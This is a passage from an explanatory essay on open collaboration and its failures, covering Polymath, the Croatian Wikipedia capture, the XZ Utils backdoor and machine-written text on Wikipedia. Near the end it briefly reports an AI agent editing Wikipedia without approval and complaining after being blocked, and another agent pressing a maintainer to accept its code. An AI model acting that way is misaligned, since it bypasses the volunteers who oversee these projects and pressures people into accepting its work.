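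Foldit also shows that Benkler's first condition is too narrow. Many players attempted the whole monkey virus enzyme puzzle, instead of each taking a part. Nearly all of them failed, but that didn't matter because the score identified the best attempts for others to build on. A crowd can therefore help with a job that can't be divided, as long as the attempts are independent and a good one is easy to recognise. The last requirement is close to Lanier's condition that a simple result should show how good an answer is.

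### A proof and a chess game

The mathematician Timothy Gowers wanted to find out whether a crowd could also do work in which each step depends on the last. In early 2009 he invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that in a game of noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, nobody can fill a fixed share of the squares, however small, without completing a line. Other mathematicians had proved this in 1991 by advanced methods, and Gowers hoped for a more elementary argument. He asked people to post ideas as they had them, even half-formed ones. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found a proof.

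Most of the mathematics came from a handful of professionals, though a schoolteacher and some students contributed too. Gowers and Terence Tao, who both took leading parts, have each won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Each comment was a small module, but knowing what to do with it required reading hundreds of others, and the leaders had to write summaries to keep the discussion usable. Benkler's conditions imply that a job like this will attract few people and depend on a core, as this one did. Given more time, Tao or Gowers might have found the proof alone.

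A later project in the same series, Polymath8, fits the conditions much better. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. His proof had several stages, each with numbers that other people could improve, and improving any stage directly improved the final result. Tao organised a group to do this, and in a few months it had reduced 70 million to 4,680. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that reduced the gap to 600. The group adopted his method and reached 246. The new ideas came from Zhang and Maynard, and the group was extremely good at using them to get stronger results.

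The chess game that Nielsen mentioned was played in 1999 between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on its moves, with a day for each move. Microsoft, which ran the match, appointed four young players to recommend moves, and people posted their analysis on a public forum. Irina Krush, who was 15, did the most to organise this analysis, working with other strong players to collect the best of it in one place. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the voters nearly always chose what she recommended. Kasparov won after 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

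The World played far better than most of its voters could have done alone, and probably better than Krush would have. The crowd was most useful for searching variations, which is easy to divide because one person can study a queen move while another studies a pawn move. It was weaker at choosing between them, because a vote from somebody who had glanced at the board counted as much as one from somebody who had analyzed it all night. Late in the game, Krush's recommendation failed to reach the voters in time, and they chose a different move. Some participants then urged everyone to throw away the queen in protest. That move won the next vote, but Microsoft disqualified it, citing ballot stuffing. Since a chess move can't be undone the way a Wikipedia edit can, the World needed somebody to filter the moves before they were played.

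These four cases are famous because they went well, so they make open collaboration look more versatile than it is. In 2007, Penguin Books and De Montfort University invited the public to write a novel, *A Million Penguins*, on a wiki. About 1,500 people edited it over five weeks. They added more and more characters and plots that never connected, and one contributor kept inserting bananas. The software was much like Wikipedia's, and the contributions were just as small. But each chapter of a novel has to be consistent with all the others, and the contributors had neither published sources to check it against nor a shared idea of what the book should be.

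## Where have hostile or partisan groups succeeded?

*A Million Penguins* suffered mainly from contributors who were amusing themselves. Other projects have been harmed deliberately, and Vinge tried to list the ways this might happen. In his 2010 notes, he treated online groups as new kinds of animals that a naturalist could sort by traits such as size, lifespan and speed of response. Under weaknesses, he listed legal attack, denial of service, hijacking, infiltration, misinformation and trickery, and he expected people to keep discovering new ones. Under governance, he included "puppetry", in which one group controls another. A further heading, malignancy, covered whether the group itself is stealing, killing or blowing things up.

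Most of these categories now have real examples. They overlap, since hijackers usually have to infiltrate a group first. Denial of service, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic, has been among the least harmful to Wikipedia. An attack in September 2019 made the site unreachable in several countries for some hours but destroyed no articles.

### Hijacking: the Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia chooses its own administrators and writes most of its own rules. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators used the Croatian edition to promote a far-right version of history. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, later concluded that they were apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.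 Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the country's wartime fascist regime, called it a "collection and labor camp". The article gave the low death counts of known deniers as much weight as historians' figures.

The group took over the Croatian edition by putting its members and allies in administrative roles. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* reconstructs the process from interviews with fifteen people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions. The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007. A "bureaucrat" can appoint and remove administrators, and for a time one member of the new group was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another member installed friends as administrators and put two allies in charge of the tool that detects people who run several accounts. One of these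 allies later fabricated data to protect him. The group settled its positions in private chats, then presented them to everyone else as agreed. An administrator used a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the far-right bias.

An editor who restored a better version of an article could expect an administrator to undo the change and perhaps block the editor, so reverting did not protect the article.

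Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and the press since 2010. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) recounts that volunteers from across Wikipedia's sister projects banned the site's leading administrator in November 2020, after finding that he had used many false accounts. The Foundation then hired an anonymous outside expert and published his assessment in June 2021. He thought the volunteers' system for handling complaints between projects had clearly failed, and he warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. A Foundation official admitted that the organization had not adequately understood the risks.

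The expert put much of the blame on a 2003 decision to have separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, although speakers of these languages can understand one another. In his view, the split let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so each edition lost the disagreements that usually keep articles balanced. The split can't be the whole explanation, because it also produced the Serbian edition, which nobody captured.

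*Governance Capture* compares how the Serbian and Croatian editions chose and controlled their leaders. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two a bureaucrat. This meant that no clique could hold all the offices. One editor estimated that the split between liberals and right-wingers was about even. The Serbian edition also had a written procedure for removing administrators, and it allowed only established accounts to vote, which made it harder to rig elections with fake accounts. In June 2021 the Croatian page on administrators still had no procedure for removing them.

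The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two editions and on people's memories of events up to eighteen years earlier. Serbian also has about 50% more native speakers than Croatian, so its edition had more potential editors. Luck may have mattered too, since the outcome in either country could have changed if a few different people had joined in 2005. After the capture ended, the new Croatian administrators began to write the missing rules, and an editor who had worked under the old administrators said, "You can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia". Editors have reported arrangements like the old Croatian one, in varying detail, on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

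### Misinformation: the Holocaust in Poland

English Wikipedia has far more editors than the Croatian edition and much firmer rules, so a dozen friends could hardly take over its positions of authority. But they may not need those positions to influence articles on a subject few other editors know well. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023) argued that a group of editors had spent about ten years skewing its coverage of Poland towards a nationalist account. The two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and disciplinary pages, and interviewed editors. They concluded that the articles exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews and how much Jews had collaborated with the Nazis, while playing down Polish antisemitism.

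One of Grabowski and Klein's examples comes from February 2019. An editor removed a paragraph alleging, among other things, that Jews had made fraudulent property claims after the war. Grabowski and Klein traced the paragraph to an essay by a writer whom editors had already agreed not to cite. A second editor put it back, saying he saw no "red flags" in it. A third deleted it as "antisemitic vandalism". A fourth restored it and complained that calling it that was a personal attack. An administrator agreed and blocked the third editor. The first editor later managed to replace the paragraph with material from historians.

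The editors the essay criticised disputed it. Two of them said it contained errors and left out much of their work, including removing some distortions. One, the media scholar Piotr Konieczny, published a rebuttal in the Polish newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza*. TeBlunthuis (2023), reviewing the essay for The Signpost's research column, accepted some of these points. (Konieczny co-writes the column but did not write the review.) Grabowski and Klein had undercounted academic citations of Richard Lukas, an author they thought Wikipedia used too much, though their corrected figures still supported the conclusion. TeBlunthuis judged the mistakes minor compared with the evidence that about a dozen editors had helped the distortions take hold.

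One reader pointed out in the comments on the review that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum includes Lukas's best-known book in a reading list. Another replied that a library's list of books is not a recommendation. Even people who have followed the dispute closely disagree about which historians are on the fringe, so it is hard for an administrator with no training in the subject to tell.

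By custom, Wikipedia's administrators punish misconduct and leave disputes about content to other editors. In TeBlunthuis's account, this rewards anyone who can turn an argument about history into complaints about conduct. An editor can accuse an opponent of rudeness in one line, but may need several pages to explain why a source misrepresents a massacre, and the word limits on complaints were too short for that. Larger groups also have an advantage, because English Wikipedia normally allows an editor to revert the same page only three times in 24 hours. Five editors who agree can therefore make fifteen reverts, while a lone opponent can make three.

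Four days after the essay was published in February 2023, the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the worst disputes on English Wikipedia, responded by opening a case on its own initiative. The Signpost called this an unusual step. The committee had already dealt with the subject several times since 2009. In May it barred three editors from the topic. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, two had been accused of distorting history, and the third had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. All three could appeal after a year.

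The committee again ruled only on conduct, which Klein criticised. But it also tightened a rule on sources, as Bri (2023) explained in The Signpost. If someone removes a source on this subject that is not a scholarly article, an academic book or the work of a reputable institution, nobody may restore it until editors agree to. This rule helps editors with better sources even when they are outnumbered. The remedy is reasonable, but it came after more than ten years of arguments and an essay of nearly sixty pages by two professional historians, and most subjects will never get that much attention from experts.

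### Infiltration: a jigsaw and a backdoor

In 2011 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $50,000 to whoever could best piece together five sets of shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego, put the shreds on a website where anyone could help arrange them, and several thousand people did. They had solved the first three puzzles and were working on the fourth when saboteurs joined and began scattering pieces that others had placed correctly. The team restored earlier arrangements, but the saboteurs came back. Three programmers in San Francisco won the prize. They relied on their own software and did not let strangers move the pieces.

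Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues (2014), in *Error and Attack Tolerance of Collective Problem Solving*, analysed the record of moves and found that the crowd corrected its own honest mistakes well but could not cope with deliberate sabotage, which also discouraged people from taking part. The team could undo damage, much as Wikipedia can, but still lost. It had a deadline, so each lost day mattered, and an unfinished jigsaw is less useful than an unfinished encyclopedia. Contests also give people a reason to attack that an encyclopedia doesn't, because a rival who can't work faster may be able to slow the leader down.

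The second case took over two years. One unpaid programmer had long maintained XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 somebody calling himself Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained that the programmer was too slow and pressed him to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions himself. Two versions from early 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let whoever held the key take control of many of the computers that installed them.

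Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine was taking about half a second longer than it should. He investigated and announced his findings on 29 March 2024. Linux distributors withdrew the bad versions within days, before most had included them in their regular releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

A maintainer's review stops ordinary vandals, but Jia Tan got around it by doing two years of good work to become a maintainer. Openness helped in the end, because Freund could inspect the program himself. But he was not looking for a backdoor, and he might not have noticed a more efficient one. One lucky discovery can't show how often infiltration succeeds, because people know only about the infiltrators who were caught.

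### Puppetry and legal attack

Covert manipulation of Wikipedia is most worrying when governments do it, but their involvement is difficult to prove. In December 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned sixteen editors in the Middle East and North Africa, saying that they had close connections with outside parties and had edited with a conflict of interest. Two human rights groups, DAWN and SMEX, claimed that the Saudi government had recruited some of Wikipedia's senior administrators in the region. The Foundation replied that their statement contained serious inaccuracies. A government can also influence Wikipedia by imprisoning editors, and the groups drew attention to two Saudi editors who had been in prison since 2020.

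Legal attacks on Wikipedia are better documented. Turkey blocked the site in April 2017 over passages that linked the Turkish state to militant groups in Syria. The Wikimedia Foundation refused to remove them, and the block lasted until January 2020, after Turkey's constitutional court had ruled against it. In 2024 the Indian news agency ANI sued the Foundation because Wikipedia's article about the agency reported accusations that it was a propaganda tool for the government. A court in Delhi ordered the Foundation to reveal who had edited the article, and later to take down a separate article about the lawsuit, which then became unavailable worldwide. India's Supreme Court overturned the second order in May 2025, more than six months later.

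In the United States, the pressure has come mostly through letters. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim federal prosecutor for Washington, questioned the Foundation's tax-exempt status and accused it of letting foreigners spread propaganda. In August two Republican committee leaders in the House of Representatives asked for records on editors whom Wikipedia had disciplined, including identifying information. Techdirt cited this inquiry in 2026 when it defended anonymity after Sanger's ban. In Britain, the Foundation went to court because it feared that new online safety rules might force it to verify editors' identities. It lost in August 2025, though the judge left room for another challenge.

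Some of the accusations behind this pressure may be correct. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, claimed in March 2025 that about thirty editors were working together against Israel. Even Grabowski and Klein disagreed about how their own research bore on this claim. Klein argued that the League had misinterpreted the research, and Grabowski objected in a letter to The Forward that she was using his work in ways he found unacceptable. But if the claim is true, stopping the editors does not require giving their names to politicians. The Arbitration Committee can bar an account from a topic without knowing who owns it, and it barred several editors from articles on Israel and Palestine in January 2025.

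Copies and reverts are little help against legal attack. A volunteer can restore a paragraph in seconds, but may be sued for doing so. The main effect is probably that some people are too afraid to write the paragraph at all. Counts of vandalism don't include this damage, because an edit that was never made leaves no record.

### Groups that are themselves destructive

Besides the dangers to constructive groups, Vinge worried that networks might strengthen groups with bad purposes. His examples of narrow populisms included gangs, vigilantes and al-Qaeda. He expected future groups to be "not so much for talking as for doing", and thought software could organise them into secret cells whose members each know only two or three others.

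Vinge's warning about nationalism in a large country is the reverse of his hope for broad populism. A nationalist movement may have hundreds of millions of members who see only their own country's view, perhaps because their government has put barriers in the network. He feared that such a movement might grow beyond the government's control and dominate the policies it was meant to support.

The barriers exist in China and Russia. China has blocked every language edition of Wikipedia since 2019. In Russia, a former head of the local Wikimedia organisation launched Ruwiki in 2023. It began as a copy of the Russian edition, and his staff have brought its articles on subjects such as the war in Ukraine closer to the official line. In both cases governments are keeping control of what people read, whereas Vinge feared that governments would lose control of their own supporters.

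Myanmar is a closer match for the general fear, though it is a much smaller country than he had in mind. In 2017 its army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported the following year that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and journalists found that army officers had secretly run popular pages there. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this. But the army had also expelled large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Facebook evidently helped the perpetrators, but it is hard to say how events would have differed without it.

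### Does online discussion make people more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested how a network might produce destructive groups without anyone intending to create one. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) and *Republic.com* (2001), he argued that people who already lean one way tend to lean further that way after talking to one another. One reason is that they hear new arguments for their side. If six people each arrive with a different reason to distrust a vaccine, all six may leave with six reasons, although none has learned anything about its effects. Another reason is that people want their group to think well of them, so someone who finds that everyone else is angrier than expected may become angrier too.

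Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in 2005 on about sixty people in Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder and groups from conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, and most groups became both more extreme and more uniform. This is good evidence that the effect can occur, but not that the internet causes much of it. The researchers chose like-minded people and put them in a room, whereas people online may meet more opponents than they do at home.

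*Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021) compares human crowds with flocks of birds and shoals of fish, whose members follow simple rules that evolution has shaped to suit the group. People evolved to live in small groups but now belong to networks of billions, in which messages travel almost instantly and algorithms determine who sees them. Companies designed these networks largely to sell advertising. The paper concludes that there is no reason to expect good collective decisions to emerge on their own, and that researchers should treat the problem as urgently as they treat climate change, acting before they fully understand it.

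This is a strong objection to the idea that connecting more people automatically makes them wiser. It is weaker as evidence of harm, because a system that nobody designed to produce good results might still produce tolerable ones. The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't try to measure how much damage social media has done.

Studies of whether the internet and social media polarise people have often found less effect than critics expected. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that political polarisation in America had grown fastest among older people, who used the internet least. Before the 2020 election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one. After three months, their political attitudes were about the same as those of users who kept the algorithmic feed. In a companion experiment,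 Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced by roughly a third the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, and also found no measurable effect on their opinions.

These are large, careful experiments, but they can't rule out harm. Three months is short compared with the years people had already spent on these sites. The experiments also changed only individual people's feeds, whereas changing the algorithm for everyone might also change what their friends, newspapers and politicians say. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the election, so the comparison group may have seen less misinformation than usual.

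Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on X, formerly Twitter. For ten days, they moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in people's feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt about two points colder. Feeds therefore seem able to worsen hostility somewhat, but the experiments don't support the claim that feeds are its main cause.

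### One page or many feeds

The same quarrelsome public uses both Wikipedia and social media. *Governance Capture* suggests that Wikipedia has resisted viral disinformation partly because it doesn't depend on advertising, and so doesn't need to promote whatever gets the most reaction. It probably also matters that all readers of a Wikipedia article see the same copy. Suppose a claim about a politician delights 30% of people and infuriates the rest. On social media it can do very well, because its supporters share it with their friends and the angry replies may help it spread. On Wikipedia, any opponent can remove it, so its supporters have to find a source or a wording that enough opponents will tolerate.

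Editors who hate each other still have a reason to negotiate because, unlike users of a feed, they can't each read a separate version of events. This may be why the politically mixed groups that Shi and colleagues studied argued more but wrote slightly better articles.

A shared page works only while opponents are present and have a fair chance of being heard. The Croatian edition had a single article on Jasenovac, but its administrators had driven away the people who would have objected to it. In the dispute over Poland, the opponents were present but outnumbered, and the administrators would not judge who was right. Separate editions for different nationalities, or a government's own copy of the encyclopedia, bring back the choice of versions that a shared page is supposed to remove.

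X has tried to build something like a shared page into its feed with Community Notes. Users can propose a correction to a post, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cuts a post's further reposts by almost half. But most proposed notes never get enough agreement to appear, and those that do often come after the post has done most of its spreading.

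## Can volunteer projects withstand cheap machine-written text?

The administrators who captured the Croatian Wikipedia had to work at it for years, and even a lone hoaxer once had to write the hoax. Language models, programs that learn from existing writing to produce fluent text, have removed most of that labour. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone can get an encyclopedia article with footnotes in about a minute.

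Editors can revert such an article as quickly as ever, but deciding whether to revert it takes longer. An editor can see at a glance that an insult doesn't belong in the article on otters. To discover that a footnote is false, the editor has to get the source, which may be a book or behind a paywall, and read enough of it to be sure the claim isn't there. False footnotes may also come from well-meaning students who trusted a chatbot, so the damage no longer depends only on the number of Breakers.

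Suppose a project has 80 volunteers who each review new articles for half an hour a day, which makes 40 hours. They skim a hand-written article in ten minutes, because few people bother to invent sources. A machine-written one needs a full check of its 20 footnotes at three minutes each, or an hour. (These numbers are made up.)

| New articles each day | Hours of review needed |
|---|---|
| 100 hand-written | 17 |
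| 100 hand-written, 20 machine-written | 37 |
| 100 hand-written, 40 machine-written | 57 |
| 100 hand-written, 20 machine-written, and reviewers can't tell which | 120 |
| 100 hand-written, 40 machine-written that reviewers may delete after five minutes | 20 |

The volunteers can cope with 20 machine-written articles a day, but at 40 they fall behind by about 500 hours a month. They are much worse off if they can't recognise which articles are machine-written, because then they have to check everything. Letting them delete machine-written articles without checking the footnotes solves the problem, but any good ones are lost too.

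### How much of the new text do machines write?

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 through two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars. GPTZero is a commercial product whose method is secret. Binoculars, which is open to inspection, uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is, since machine-written prose tends to be unusually predictable. They set each detector to flag about 1 percent of articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with language models.

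GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4 percent, and Binoculars flagged 96. Subtracting the expected false alarms from GPTZero's figure leaves about 4.4 percent. Both detectors flagged 45 of the same articles, compared with about five expected by chance, and no older article was flagged by both. Most of the 45 are therefore very probably machine-written. The researchers did not estimate how many machine-written articles both detectors missed, so the true share could be much higher.

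They also read the 45 articles. Eight were advertisements, including one for an estate in the United Kingdom that the moderator who deleted the page described as "coincidentally up for sale at the moment". Another eight pushed a political view. One user had changed the result of an Albanian conflict from mixed to a victory, then generated a new article about it. But other articles seemed to come from people who knew a lot about snakes or fungi and used the program as a writing aid.

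The newest figures come from Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who helped found WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for machine-written text. She worked with Pangram, a company that makes a detector. *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, in IBTimes UK, reports that its detector flagged about 20 percent of new articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15 or 16 percent in early 2026. It flagged nothing when she tested it on text from before ChatGPT. The late 2025 figure is about four times the one for August 2024, but the two are not directly comparable because the later count used a different detector and included drafts, many of which never become articles.

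Evidence that a machine wrote a sentence doesn't show that the sentence is false. The most thorough check of whether such sentences are accurate comes from Wiki Education, an American charity whose courses bring in about 19 percent of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports that staff ran all 3,078 articles participants had created since 2022 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles. Only 7 percent had invented sources, but more than two thirds cited real, relevant sources for claims those sources did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification in this way.

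The charity gave no comparable figure for articles that students had written themselves, and students misread sources too, so some of these failures might have happened anyway. But it is hard to believe that a student working from a book would get nearly every sentence wrong. The staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the participants had spent producing them.

Models have improved since then, and Wiki Education warned that its findings might not hold through 2026. So far, the main change seems to be in the kind of error they make. Lebleu says that invented references are now much rarer, but that citations which don't support the text remain "extremely commonplace". In June 2026, Jimmy Wales thought that newer models made up less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). These are impressions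 from experience, and nobody seems to have repeated Wiki Education's check on text from the latest models. The change may even make reviewing harder, since an invented book is easier to catch than a real one that doesn't support the text.

### Wikipedia's rules on language models

English Wikipedia's editors first sped up deletion. Deleting an article normally involves a week of discussion, but in August 2025 they adopted a rule that lets administrators delete unreviewed machine-written pages at once. The rule, which is the remedy in the last row of the table, works only on pages with obvious signs of carelessness, such as a remark addressed to the chatbot's user or a reference that doesn't exist. If Lebleu is right that invented references are disappearing, the rule will catch a shrinking share of machine-written pages.

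In March 2026 Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2 to ban the use of language models for writing or rewriting any article text, according to ARY News' *Wikipedia bans editors from using AI to generate article content* (2026). An earlier guideline had said only that the models should not generate new articles "from scratch". The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, and they may use one to translate an article if they know the original language well enough to check the result.

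Forty-two voters is very few for a site with tens of thousands of active editors, but it fits a long decline in participation in running the site. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, found that the share of active editors who joined policy discussions each month fell from about 7 percent at its peak to 0.8 percent by June 2025.

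It is hard to prove that someone has broken a ban on machine-written text. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which frequent users of language models correctly judged whether an article was machine-written about 90 percent of the time. Suppose such a person checks 100 new articles, 15 of them machine-written, and is equally accurate about both kinds. They would correctly flag 13 or 14 and wrongly flag eight or nine, so almost four in ten of the articles they flagged would be human-written. The new rule allows for such mistakes by requiring "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs" before editors punish anyone, as quoted in IBTimes Singapore's *No AI Writing Allowed*.

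It is too early to say how well the ban works. The fall in Pangram's figure from 20 percent to 15 or 16 is encouraging, but the lower figure is for "early 2026", which must include at least some weeks before the March vote. Lebleu herself says that the models' text may simply be getting harder to detect.

Wiki Education has better evidence that supervision can help. Starting in autumn 2025, it ran participants' edits through Pangram in near real time, emailed anyone whose text was flagged, and removed flagged text from live articles unless the participant could point to the passage supporting each claim. Based on the earlier trend, staff had expected about 25 percent of participants to add machine-written text to articles, but only 5 percent triggered an alert for text in articles. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reported that the flagged share of student text had fallen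 since spring 2025 to just above 10 percent, with most of the flagged text in practice pages.

Much of the drop is probably real, but the 25 percent figure was a projection, and there was no comparison group. Participants who know that a detector checks their text also have a reason to disguise it, and the charity admits that it can't measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses.

Some participants removed the text themselves after they received the email. But these participants had teachers and paid staff to guide them, and most new Wikipedia editors have neither.

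A language model can also now edit with hardly any human involvement. Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026) describes TomWikiAssist, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) set up by the technology chief of a financial modelling company. It opened a Wikipedia account in late February 2026 and edited articles on subjects such as Long Bets. When volunteers asked, it told them it was an AI agent, and they blocked it indefinitely for using machine-written text and running without approval. Complaints about the questioning then appeared on its blog. In a British test the same year, an agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. The Wikipedia case was easy to resolve because the agent answered honestly, but an operator with something to hide could prevent an agent from doing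 so.

The case for a complete ban depends on how often machine-written text is wrong. If two thirds of such articles fail verification, deleting them unread loses little. If a future model failed only one time in twenty, the ban would throw away 19 sound articles for each bad one. But in the worked example, volunteers would still need 20 hours of checking to find each bad article, so they might reasonably prefer the ban even then.

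### Lost readers and lost editors

A project can keep bad text out and still fail because people stop visiting. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* cites the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that human page views from March to August 2025 were 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. The count depends on distinguishing people from bots, which is getting harder. A surge of visits from Brazil in May turned out to come from bots.

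404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Foundation fears fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors. Wales called the fall significant but "not catastrophic", according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia is funded by donations and sells no advertising, so it loses no money directly when page views fall. The danger is to recruitment, because almost every editor starts as a reader. The eventual drop in newcomers will probably be smaller than the 8 percent fall in visits, because the people who left probably weren't typical readers. Someone who wants only the height of a mountain can get it from a chatbot, and was never very likely to start editing.

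Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked at readers and editors separately. They took popular articles created since 2020, had the model behind the early ChatGPT write an article under each title, and measured how similar the two texts were. They then compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have lost the most readers and editors.

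Among articles up to six months old, those that ChatGPT could imitate lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative to the others. The difference in edits was not statistically significant, and for older articles it was close to zero. These relative losses arose because activity on the other articles rose, while activity on those ChatGPT could imitate hardly changed. The study is decent evidence that chatbots affected what people read, but only weak evidence that they affected what people edited. Its data end in November 2023, when chatbots were much less capable and fewer people used them.

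Reeves and colleagues followed Wikipedia editing until July 2025. The number of editors had been falling since about 2007, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. Just after ChatGPT's release, edits to policy pages fell by 22 percent relative to article edits, and edits to the discussions of those pages fell by 25 percent on the same measure. They found no lasting change in the trend of either. Because they used article editing as the baseline, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had reduced that too, and they would have missed an equal drop in every kind of editing. The evidence supports little more than the group's own conclusion, given in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*, that its work "did not confirm the most alarmist scenario".

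Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has done much worse. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to get, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to those sites. The number of questions had been declining slowly for years before the release, but it kept falling steeply after those six months, and by 2025 it was about as low as in the site's early days.

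Researchers disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. In *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, and that Reddit's forums for programmers did not shrink. They suggested that people stay where they have social ties.

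Wikipedia has also held up better for a simpler reason. On Stack Overflow, people contribute by asking questions, which stay on the site with their answers for others to read. When someone asks a chatbot instead, Stack Overflow loses both a reader and a contribution, while Wikipedia loses only a page view when one of its readers does the same. Banning machine-written text doesn't help with this loss. Stack Overflow banned machine-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, but people still stopped asking questions there.

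### Can the same tools help the volunteers?

If checking footnotes is the bottleneck, a program that checks them could matter more than any ban. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks for citations unlikely to support their claims and searches the web for better ones. For the 10 percent of citations it rated worst, human judges preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70 percent of the time. Lebleu says a member of the cleanup project has now made a verifier based on a language model, though with "no guarantee that it will be correct every time".

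An unreliable verifier can still save a lot of work. Suppose it flags five doubtful footnotes in an article with 20, and a volunteer checks only those. Checking the article then takes 15 minutes instead of the hour in the worked example, and checking 40 machine-written articles takes ten hours instead of 40. Whether this is safe depends on how many of the 15 footnotes it passes are false, and there is no published error rate for the cleanup project's tool. The editor who found mistakes in 28 of 31 featured articles worked in a similar way, using ChatGPT to suggest possible mistakes and then deciding which were real.

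Students in seven of Wiki Education's classes also found chatbots useful for research. They filed 102 reports about using one and called it helpful in 87 percent of them, for instance in finding sources or noticing gaps in an article. No student reported using a chatbot to draft text, but the reports went to Wiki Education, which had told students not to do this.

Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but, by one editor's estimate, only about 2.5 percent as many active contributors. A Korean editor built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles and repair their links, templates and footnotes. For *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten of its users and analysed its publicly tagged edits. Only 55 people used the tool in its first ten months, most of them very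 experienced, but they created 11.1 percent of the edition's new articles and added 27 percent of its new text.

Reviewing did not keep pace with translation. One user compared the tool's output with the English original and with Google Translate's version before revising it, while another usually published at once and planned to check later. An administrator counted 3,366 translations still waiting for review. The community formed a team to work through them, and in February 2026 it limited how many times a day each person could use the tool. This is a real case of the worked example, among well-meaning people who wanted the tool. It also suggests that a small community can notice the problem and limit new translations before the backlog becomes unmanageable.

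Some of the tool's users take the English footnotes largely on trust. One checked the sources freely available online, but found that those needing a library were often hard to get from Korea, and said, "Ultimately, you have to trust it." A false citation that a chatbot put into an English article can therefore reach Korean readers appearing to have the support of two Wikipedia editions. Some editors also worried that Korean Wikipedia would come to mirror the English one, and organised events to write about local subjects. Song and colleagues are not entirely detached, since one of them belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which paid for the tool, but they report these problems plainly.

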